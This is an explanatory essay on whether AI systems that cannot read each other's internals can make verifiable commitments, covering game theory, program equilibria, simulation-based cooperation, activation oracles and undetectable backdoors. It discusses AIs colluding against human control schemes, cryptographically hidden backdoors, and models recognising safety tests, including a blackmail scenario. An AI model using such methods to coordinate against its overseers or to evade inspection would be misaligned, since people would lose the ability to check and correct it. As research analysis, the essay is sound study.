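# Can AI systems that cannot read each other build institutions and commitments they can verify?

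## The question, and the argument that opaque AIs cannot trust each other

Verifiable commitments between AI systems are arrangements by which one AI binds its own later conduct and another can confirm that the binding is real. Research on them draws on game theory, mathematical logic and computer security. The motive is practical, since AI systems that act for different owners, or pursue different ends of their own, could often gain by dealing with each other if each had grounds to rely on the other. One way to get those grounds would be to look inside the other system and see what it is going to do. But the most capable AI systems are large neural networks, which are enormous arrays of numbers inside, and nobody can read a plan directly from those numbers. An agent whose future behaviour others cannot work out by inspecting its internals is an *opaque agent*. Whether two opaque agents could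 ever make a deal that both can count on is sharply disputed.

George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky had that disagreement in public on 15 August 2023, in a ninety-minute YouTube debate moderated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Hotz is a programmer who first became known for hacking the iPhone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI that is smarter than people. They spent much of the debate on how fast AI would advance and whether it could kill everyone. About halfway through, Hotz asked how AIs made of large inscrutable matrices were supposed to cooperate with one another, and near the end he returned to the question and called it the crux. Yudkowsky granted that almost anything can look inscrutable to a human, but he did not accept that superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far beyond human ability, would look that way to each other.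 He expected them to have every reason to find a way to cooperate and the intelligence to find one, but he did not describe how they would do it.

Hotz set out his side on his blog the next day. He thought the question was whether AIs will come to resemble formal systems or stay "inscrutable weight matrices", and he expected them to stay inscrutable more or less for ever. He was 99% sure that two complex systems working under real-world time limits could not cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard model of a deal that each side is tempted to break.

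Some people hope to control advanced AIs by playing them off against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, which opposes this plan, describes it as putting AIs with conflicting goals into positions where each does best by betraying the others and siding with people. If AIs can make binding deals among themselves, the plan probably fails. James Miller's *The Interpretability Paradox in AGI Development* suggests that the worst case for humanity may be one in which powerful AIs can understand the inner workings of AIs and people can't. Hotz was more optimistic because he pictured AIs too busy fighting each other to unite against anyone. That step is weak even if the rest of his argument holds. As a viewer objected in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, AIs that fail to cooperate with each other need not be friendly to people,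 and they might still out-negotiate people without any unbreakable pacts. Whether opaque agents can bind themselves to each other is a separate, narrower question.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the usual story a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. Whoever confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole; if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) strips the story down to two moves, *cooperate* (stay silent) and *defect* (confess), and four payoffs: the temptation T of defecting on a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual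 defection, and the payoff S of the cooperator whom the other exploits. Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Here T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The same numbers apply to a simple exchange. Suppose two AIs each hold a block of computing time that is worth 1 to its holder and 3 to the other, perhaps because of where the machines are located. Cooperating means handing over the block. If both cooperate, each gives up 1 and receives 3, a gain of 2. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 and the other gains 3.

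Defecting in this game is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, on average, while defecting is worth 3*p*. So a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate, even if it can predict the other player's move perfectly, as long as that move does not depend on its own. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could defect and get 3 instead of 2.

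The argument depends largely on the game being "one-shot", or played only once. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran the first experiment with the game in 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single play. He added that when the game goes on indefinitely, a player can cooperate until the first betrayal and defect ever after, and that two players who both follow this rule can be in equilibrium. The threat of losing future gains keeps them cooperating. A single play has no such threat, and the bargains that Hotz and Yudkowsky had in mind, over who gets the resources of a world without human control, might well be of that kind. Miller reports a similar worry from the economist Robin Hanson, that the members of any coalition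 formed to seize what others own have to avoid turning on each other once they have won, which the French revolutionaries failed to do.

### Commitments and institutions

A binding promise can help where a better forecast does not. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on building AI that cooperates, distinguishes between failures of cooperation caused by poor information and those caused by an inability to make credible promises or threats. The prisoner's dilemma is purely a commitment problem. Both players know everything about the game, and more talk or understanding changes nothing. But suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. An unconditional promise to cooperate would be useless, because the other player would defect and get 3 instead of 2.

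A *commitment* is an arrangement that fixes or constrains an agent's later action and that others can count on. The survey distinguishes hard devices, which remove options (an invading army that burns its boats cannot retreat), from soft ones, which attach a penalty, such as a fine, to breaking one's word. Conditional commitments are harder to build than unconditional ones because they bind an agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Most conditional commitments in human society need the consent of several parties, as contracts do. An exception is the promise some US states have each made to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same.

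According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a commitment is credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. That belief can be mistaken, so when parties have a motive to deceive each other, the evidence for a commitment matters as much as the commitment itself. The paper also warns that the ability to make credible commitments can do harm as well as good. An AI becomes a safer partner if it can bind itself to erase any private information it receives, but it also becomes better at extortion if it can bind itself to carry out threats.

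Many commitments depend on an *institution*, a set of rules, and something that applies them, that several parties rely on in dealing with each other. A court is an institution, and so is a program that two firms agree will run an auction between them. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) treats the two cases alike. It models an institution as a program whose source code other programs can read, and compares this to a company reading another company's bylaws before it acts. (Game theorists study the choice of such programs under the name *program equilibrium*.) The comparison also helps separate two things that the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate blurred, the *principal*, which is the agent whose interests are at stake, and its *delegate*, the simpler program it submits to act or negotiate for it. A delegate can be readable even when its principal is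 not, just as outsiders can read a company's bylaws without being able to read its directors' minds.

### The sceptical argument

Hotz made his case in conversation and in a short blog post, so the steps are partly a reconstruction. They run roughly as follows:

1. To trust another agent in a one-shot deal, an agent must know how the other will act in it.
2. To know how the other will act, it must be able to read the other's internals.
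3. The internals of advanced AIs are unreadable, to other AIs as well as to people.
4. So advanced AIs cannot trust each other in a one-shot deal, and each of them defects.

Given the payoffs above, "how the other will act" has to mean how it will act *in response*. An agent needs to know that the other will cooperate if and only if the agent itself does.

Jonathan Paulson compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans reading each other's MRI scans. A scan gives real information about a person's brain and is hard for her to fake, but nobody can tell from it whether she will repay a loan. Neural networks are similarly hard to read. The code in the ordinary sense is short and specifies little beyond which numbers to multiply, and everything that distinguishes an honest partner from a cheat is in those numbers.

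Hotz knew that MIRI had shown cooperation to be possible for "modal agents", idealised programs that decide what to do by proving things about each other. But he could not see how practical AIs would prove such things, and he thought the problem was clearly unsolvable for programs in general. He also would not want to give his source code to someone he was negotiating with. That objection is serious even if AIs turn out to be able to read each other's code, because the other side could use the code to look for an agent's weaknesses as well as to predict its behaviour.

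The argument's conclusion follows if its premises hold, but each premise is open to question. The MRI comparison works best for an AI that only inspects another's weights. An AI that has a copy of those weights can also run them to see what the other AI would do, though this may bring complications. A person cannot do that with a scan of someone's brain. AIs may also be able to redesign themselves, or each other, to be easier to understand, while people are stuck with the brains they have.

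Knowledge of behaviour does not require readable internals among human beings, who buy from strangers every day because credit cards, consumer law and courts protect the sale. A sceptic can fairly answer that no court has authority over the two superintelligent AIs in the scenario that worried Yudkowsky. But the argument then applies only to agents with no outside enforcer and no future dealings to protect, and most dealings between AIs in the near term will not be like that.

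Hotz is right that no method can determine the behaviour of every possible program, but that does not establish his conclusion. Two parties to a deal only need to determine how the particular programs they bring to it will behave, and a party that wants the deal has a motive to bring one that is easy to analyse.

Those who think opaque AIs can cooperate answer the sceptic in different ways. Yudkowsky and others expect AIs to read each other, arguing that a superintelligence could understand internals that baffle people. Vladimir Nesov proposes that AIs act through readable delegates, so that nobody has to read the AI itself. Wei Dai proposes that AIs jointly build a successor and hand their resources to it. This is meant to remove the need to predict the other party's later conduct, since a party that has given everything away has little left to cheat with.

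### Three questions for any mechanism

All of these routes make the two AIs rely on some mechanism, whether a piece of code they have read, a delegate, a shared program or a new agent. In the earlier example of exchanging computing time, the two AIs could agree on a short program that receives the access keys to both blocks and swaps them once it has both.

What the program does is a question about its text, and the AIs can investigate it by reading, testing or mathematical proof. Even a short, readable program can be hard to predict. Critch and his co-authors present programs a few lines long that one would expect to defect against each other but that in fact cooperate, and others that do the reverse. An AI that misjudges the program it has agreed to may hand over its keys under a condition it never meant to accept.

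Even if each AI has checked every line of the other's program, a different program, or the same one with a small alteration, may be running on the machine that receives the keys. Critch and colleagues avoid this problem in their models by assuming that each institution sees the other's true operating procedures. Outside a model, somebody has to supply evidence that the program shown is the one running, and an AI that shows a harmless program while running a predatory one stands to collect the full 3.

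A correct program that runs exactly as agreed may still settle nothing if the party that dislikes the result can ignore it. Much depends on what the program physically controls. If it holds the only working keys, the swap takes place even if one of the AIs has changed its mind. If each AI has kept duplicate keys and can lock the other out an hour later, the result doesn't bind either of them.

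## How much one AI can see of another, and how much it needs to see

Suppose that one of the two AIs in the computing-time example sends the other a complete copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The recipient can then compute how the sender would respond to any particular message. But before it hands over its keys, it needs to predict whether the sender will cooperate when the deal takes place, whatever the exact wording, timing and side offers. It can't do this by checking every possible input. If a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a vocabulary of 100,000 of them, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of a thousand tokens, which is too many to test.

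To cover every input at once, the recipient has to reason about the program instead of running it. A sceptic like Hotz can point here to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a property in what they do, such as "cooperates when offered a trade", and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose a checker could do this for "cooperates when offered a trade". For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then cooperates. The new program would cooperate if and only if *P* finishes, so the checker could tell for every *P* whether it finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

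Rice's theorem still allows a good deal of verification. A checker can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, as long as it may sometimes return "can't tell", and putting a fixed limit on every loop is one way to make a program it can check. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit, since anyone can find out whether a program cooperates within a million steps by running it for a million steps. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so if the length of the conversation is capped, its behaviour is decidable in principle, and the obstacle is the size of the search. Rice's theorem therefore supports the sceptic less than it seems to, and cryptography provides a stronger argument.

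### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. Such a backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient procedure can tell the doctored classifier from an honestly trained one.

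Their first construction works on any model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The doctored model looks for a valid signature hidden in inconspicuous digits of the input and changes its answer if it finds one. Someone who can only send the model questions would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it misbehaves. But someone who has the model's weights might notice the part of it that checks signatures.

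The second construction remains hidden even under full inspection. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. A client who can examine the finished weights, the training data and those random numbers would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable to tell the doctored model from a clean one. For one kind of model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another, it is the "planted clique" problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

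This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligent AIs would understand each other. The guarantee covers every efficient algorithm, so a more intelligent reader does no better unless it can break the underlying assumptions. Nobody has proved those assumptions, though, and the guarantee against full inspection covers only two simple kinds of model, networks with a single hidden layer and models that use random Fourier features. Goldwasser and her co-authors leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same trick. The owner of a backdoor also needs a way to get an altered input to the model, which is easy in a negotiation because each side reads the other's messages.

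Two parties can prevent the trick if, before training, they agree on the algorithm and generate the random numbers jointly, and the trainer then proves that it ran the algorithm as agreed. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, this requires considerably more work from the trainer than ordinary training, and it helps only where the trainer supplies computing power and no expertise. It can't help two AIs that already exist. The suspicious party could instead train the model a little further to try to damage a backdoor, but the signature-based kind can persist through such training. Adding random noise to every input works only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret alterations are.

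### Models that read other models

An honest partner may have no backdoor, and then the question is how much a reader can learn from its internals. Since late 2025, researchers have made quick progress on this by using language models to interpret *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while a network processes a particular input.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-English questions about activations they were given as input. In one test, twenty models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. The margin was smaller in a test with models that followed hidden coded instructions, 59% against 52%. The first result is more impressive because the oracle had never seen activations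 from the secret-keeping models. But those models had learned only to keep the secret out of their answers, not to hide it from an oracle, and an AI that expects an inspection might well prepare for it.

Oracles also make things up. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in *Building Better Activation Oracles* and still found frequent hallucination. On the secret-word task, they report 46.6% accuracy when the oracle reads the activations at a single token. When they asked ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%. Only 19.4% of cases passed this filter, so an AI that checked its partners this way would get a usable answer about one time in five. Open questions are harder still. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text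 answers were too generic to check.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't rely on questions. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, and the finished systems recover 60–80% of the variation in the original activations. The descriptions usually get the theme right but often get the details wrong. Still, they reflect some of what the model is doing. When a description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited it to say "mouse" and converted the edit back into activations, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

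But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers started such a system off with deliberately implausible descriptions. It learned to rebuild activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An AI that relied on this method would need an independent way to check the descriptions.

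In all of these experiments, the reader began as a copy of the model it was reading, or of that model's parent. Two AIs from rival developers would not be related in this way. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what activates particular internal patterns in Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each description by how well it predicted the real pattern. On ordinary activations, Llama scored 49.7 out of 100 at explaining itself, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 21.1 at explaining Llama. A Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters scored 33.8, still well below the smaller model explaining itself, even after the researchers aligned its internal numbers with the smaller model's.

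Later results suggest that another model can overcome much of this disadvantage. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter that translates one model's activations into a form that another can read. With it, Qwen3-4B answered questions about Llama's activations almost as well as Llama did (0.274 against 0.286 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer). The questions were about text that Llama had just read, such as a person's profession, and neither score is high. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that Qwen and Llama models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own when given the same training examples. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations from other model families did.

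Whether or not models have a special view of themselves, an outsider seems able to learn to read a foreign model to some extent, but only with a great deal of access. The adapter method used more than a million training examples, so a partner would have to let the other side run its network at length before any deal. Accuracy is also still far too low for a one-shot bargain with high stakes. Error rates may fall quickly, but even a more accurate reader would still be unable to detect a hidden trigger of the sort that Goldwasser and her co-authors constructed.

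### Behaviour under test

An AI could test its partner instead of reading it, by running thousands of trial deals in which the partner would gain by betraying it. Even if the partner cooperates every time, this is weak evidence if it can recognise a test, because an agent that plans to defect has good reason to cooperate until the deal is real.

Current models seem to recognise tests, sometimes without saying so. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the readings that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took from its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Readings that indicated suspicion were more common across a range of tests than in real use,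 where they appeared in 2 of 50 coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. The other party to a deal sees the same good behaviour whether the model would always act that way or does so only because it suspects a test. The best remedy is probably to make trial deals and real ones look alike, which is difficult when the real one involves moving actual resources.

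### When partial sight is useless

All this evidence is partial, so it matters how much an AI needs, and game theory can make that question precise. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then picks an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces the complete reading with a partial one. In its model, players choose from a finite set of programs, and each program receives a *belief*, a list of probabilities for which of these programs the opponent has submitted. Write τ₁(*Q*) for the belief that player 1's program receives when player 2 submits *Q*, and τ₂(*P*) for the belief that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits *P*. If τ₁(*Q*) puts probability 1 on *Q* for every *Q*, the belief always identifies player 2's program. If τ₁(*Q*) is the same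 for every *Q*, it gives no information about which program player 2 submitted.

The key concept is an *undetectable deviation*, a change in what an agent does that leaves everything the other side observes unchanged. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program *P* it might submit, every belief its program might receive and every action *x*, there is a program *P′* that plays *x* on receiving that belief and looks the same as *P* to the other side, meaning τ₂(*P′*) = τ₂(*P*). The definition for player 2 is the same with the roles swapped.

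The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the program game's pure equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.) Being able to read each other's programs then makes no difference to which outcomes the players can sustain.

For the proof, let *P* and *Q* be programs in equilibrium that play actions *a* and *b*. Let *x* be player 1's best reply to *b* in the original game. Since player 1 has undetectable deviations, some program *P′* plays *x* on receiving τ₁(*Q*) and has τ₂(*P′*) = τ₂(*P*). If player 1 switches to *P′*, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still plays *b*, so player 1 gets the payoff of *x* against *b*. Since *P* and *Q* are in equilibrium, this payoff cannot be higher than that of *a* against *b*, so *a* is also a best reply to *b*. By the same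 reasoning for player 2, *b* is a best reply to *a*, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

In the other direction, each player can submit a program that plays its part in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, regardless of what the program receives. A player who switches programs then changes only its own action, which cannot raise its payoff because the original actions form a Nash equilibrium.

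The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so under these conditions the AIs with their blocks of computing time are again left with mutual defection. Either of them could replace a cooperative program with a look-alike that defects, and get 3 instead of 2. The first half of the proof uses only player 1's deviations, so mutual cooperation is ruled out in a pure equilibrium even if only one player can make this swap.

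The theorem makes the sceptic's argument more exact and narrower. What matters is whether the part an AI reveals fixes what it will do in this deal. That part can be very small, but even publishing almost all of the weights is not enough if the unpublished remainder determines the action. A backdoor that survives full inspection comes very close to an undetectable deviation, because its owner can change what the model does without the other side noticing. Duclaux and colleagues observe that an agent known only through its behaviour on certain test inputs can do anything on all others, so testing restrains it only if it can't tell the real occasion from a test.

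### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes as transparency rises from none to complete, using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the computing-time example. Their library holds eight programs. Two always make the same move, four simulate the opponent against fixed programs and react to what they find, and two search for proofs about what the opponent will do.

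The experiment varies two quantities. The *caution level* is the minimum probability a program must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates. The *transparency level* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Picking out one program from eight takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The signals blur together similar programs, meaning either programs that act alike against most opponents or programs whose code looks alike. At each setting, the researchers computed every equilibrium and also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

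At caution 0.8, with signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. The transparency threshold is lower for less cautious programs. At caution 0.5 it is 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. At caution 1, where programs require certainty, cooperation is possible only with full transparency. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every setting.

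The jump is probably so sharp largely because of the design. Each program switches from defection to cooperation when its belief crosses a fixed level, so a tiny change in the signal can change the outcome of the whole game. The result at caution 1 also follows from the design, because any signal short of full transparency leaves some probability that the other program always defects. A few of the outcomes between programs depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the answer differs from the one assumed, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold.

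A library of eight programs cannot show what happens when players may write any program they like. "Equilibrium" here means that no player gains by switching to one of the other seven. No two of the eight act alike against every opponent, so when signals are behavioural, even a little transparency gives each program a distinct signature and makes every deviation detectable. Cooperation still fails at a transparency of 0.47, so it can fail in ways other than the one the theorem describes. A real opponent could write a ninth program that resembles a cooperative one in every visible respect but defects. The figure of 0.48 also doesn't translate into a target for neural networks, because nobody has a comparable list of possibilities for them. The more modest point that cooperation doesn't always need full transparency does carry over.

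### Seeing only how alike two programs are

Two AIs may know little about each other except that they are alike, for instance because the same company trained both. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied this case in *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023). In their games, as Duclaux and colleagues describe them, each program receives a single number measuring how similar it is to its opponent, and chooses its action (or the odds of each action) based on that number alone.

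This could support cooperation. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the difference between us is small enough, otherwise defect". Both cooperate, and each gets 2. If one player switches to plain defection, that player becomes visibly different, so the opponent defects too and the player who switched gets 0. The idea is attractive for opaque agents because neither side has to understand the other's workings.

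Much depends on what the number measures. If it compares code or weights, a player might change only the line that decides its action. The difference would stay tiny and the deviation would be practically undetectable, so the opponent would cooperate and the cheat would collect 3. The number has to reflect what the programs would do in this particular game, and someone has to compute it honestly.

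### Whether it is safe to be seen

So far the agents have had no reason to mind being read. Hotz did mind, and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which he would be right to. Two countries are close to war over some territory. The first proposes a way to divide it but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army or a weak one. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and the first doesn't know which. A surprise attack on the right place would benefit the first country, but it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it could gain by attacking the right one. As long as the two places seem equally likely, it attacks neither.

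A strong second country would like to prove its strength to get a better offer. But inspectors who came to assess its army would also discover the weak point, so it keeps them out. The first country still thinks the second is probably weak and offers too little, and they fight a war that harms both. Being able to disclose doesn't help the second country because it must reveal everything or nothing, and it has no protection if the first country exploits what it learns.

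DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices and reveals its owner's secrets only to those whose devices meet agreed terms. In the example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself to leave the weak point alone and offer a fair division. If a player's device doesn't meet the terms, that player learns nothing and the others punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support, in equilibrium, any achievable result that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others did their worst to it. That includes every efficient result, so the war is avoidable in principle. The theorem doesn't determine which of these results the players will choose.

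This is a good reply to the claim that negotiators must keep everything hidden, but it assumes that each player can read the other's device, which Hotz doubts. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems aren't transparent enough, and that independently trained networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. They also note that anyone who reads a device's code may learn its owner's secrets. One remedy they suggest is a modular design that keeps private information separate from the strategy, so that others can read only the strategy.

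That would protect a fact such as the location of a weak point, but it would not help an AI whose weakness lies in the strategy itself. For example, if certain wording reliably gets the AI to accept a bad price, anyone who reads the strategy can look for that wording. Their other suggestion handles this case better, but it requires each side to trust a sealed box. Copies of both AIs inspect each other inside the box and report only what the devices decide, and the box erases its contents if a copy tries to send anything else out.

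## Predicting another AI by running a copy of it

An AI can't test its partner on every possible message, but it may not have to. If the deal depends on one decision on one known input, the AI can run a copy of its partner on that input and see what the copy does, without understanding how it works internally. Hidden triggers like those Goldwasser and her co-authors built are no danger here if the input is exactly the same, because whatever sets off a trigger in the real deal also sets it off in the trial run.

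In a prisoner's dilemma, though, that input has to include the AI that is making the prediction. In the computing-time example, the first AI has to run the second against a copy of the first to predict whether the second will hand over its keys. The obvious program runs this simulation, then cooperates if the simulated opponent cooperates and defects otherwise. This works as a conditional commitment if only one side uses it, but if both do, each simulation starts another and neither AI ever produces an answer.

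### A program that sometimes doesn't look

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress with a small change. Let ε (epsilon) be a small probability, such as 1%. Each time the program runs, it does the following:

1. With probability ε, it cooperates at once, without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the program that the opponent faces.
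3. It then makes the same move as the simulated opponent.

Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded FairBot. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

When two FairBots meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chance that the chain is still going after *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that is 37% after 100 runs and about 0.004% after 1,000. Because this chance shrinks towards zero, the programs finish with probability 1. The last run cooperates, the run that called it copies that move, and so on up to the program whose move counts, so both FairBots always cooperate.

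A player might still hope to do better with a different program. Suppose its program cooperates with probability *p* when it faces a FairBot. The FairBot then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The player gains 3 whenever the FairBot hands over its block of computing time and loses 1 whenever it hands over its own, so its average payoff is 3*q* − *p*. Substituting for *q* gives

3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

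If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *p*, so the player does best by cooperating every time, which gives a payoff of 2. Another FairBot does that, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. Above 2/3, the FairBot cooperates blindly so often that defecting against it gives a higher payoff. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) gives the same limit for payoffs that are all 1 higher, and proves that FairBots cooperate with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents instead of running them.

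The choice of ε is a compromise between speed and safety:

| ε | Average length of the chain of simulations | What a constant defector earns against a FairBot | What the FairBot earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

So a FairBot is slightly exploitable, but its owner can make the loss as small as desired, given enough compute to run the longer chain of simulations.

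The earliest cooperative programs in this literature were more fragile because they cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. An extra space in the code was enough to make two of them defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a FairBot can deal with programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, because it reacts only to what its opponent does. This directly challenges one step in Hotz's argument, the claim that an agent must read another's internals to know how it will act.

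### Several players and shared random numbers

A FairBot can't simply simulate two opponents instead of one, because each run would start 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, so simulations would multiply faster than they ended.

Cooper and her co-authors solve this by controlling the random numbers. Each program receives a list of them and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. If the count is three, it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on the same list with one, two or three numbers removed from the front. Those runs have counts of two, one and zero, so every branch ends at the same point in the list. Most of the many runs are duplicates, so a program that stores its results finishes in a reasonable time on average. It can also react to the whole history of simulated moves,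 whereas a FairBot reacts only to the last one.

Cooper and colleagues prove that when programs simulate each other and all receive the same random list, any achievable set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Game theorists call results of this type *folk theorems*. The possible outcomes include fair and efficient ones as well as lopsided ones.

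Without a shared list, each program has to simulate the others with its own random numbers, and some of these outcomes are lost. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the loot gets 14. Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can force a split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer alone cannot stop a defector. Suppose the first pirate defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the other two detects this in simulation at most three-quarters of the time, and their simulations are independent, so both hire a lawyer in at most 9/16 of cases. The first pirate then averages 10.75, which beats the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66. Cooper and her co-authors prove that no program that relies only on running the others can keep all three pirates cooperating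 without shared random numbers. (Their proof excludes programs that punish a defector by refusing to finish.)

The pirates' punishment works only if two of them carry it out together. This problem doesn't arise when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's move. In such games, the folk theorem holds even with private random numbers. The exchange of computing time is one of these games, since handing over a block lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, whatever the receiver does.

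### One simulation that both agents watch

Two FairBots each run their own chain of simulations. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) instead imagine a single device that simulates both agents together and shows them the result before they act. One simulation is not enough to make them cooperate. After watching it, the agents know that they are real and that their own move can no longer influence the other's, so they defect whatever they saw.

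The device works if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. To keep the chain finite, each attempt to start a further simulation fails with some probability, say 1%. The agents in the deepest simulation watch nothing and act first. Those one level up watch them and then act, and this continues up to the real agents, whose moves are the only ones that count. An agent that has watched forty nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or simulated.

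Kovarik and his co-authors prove that this is strategically the same as playing the game repeatedly for an uncertain number of rounds. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt to start a simulation succeeds. The device then runs *k* simulations with probability *s*ᵏ(1 − *s*). In a repeated game whose payoffs are multiplied by *s* each round, the round after *k* earlier ones has the same share of the total weight. Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same average payoff in both games, so the games have the same equilibria.

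Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have watched a defection. However many simulations an agent has watched, the chance that it is real is 1 − *s*. An agent that defects gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the real opponent sees the defection and defects too, leaving it with 0. Defecting therefore brings 3(1 − *s*) on average, while cooperating brings 2. The agent cooperates as long as 3(1 − *s*) is at most 2, so simulation attempts may fail up to two-thirds of the time. The same limit applies to ε in the FairBot, because ε and 1 − *s* both set how often the chain of simulations ends.

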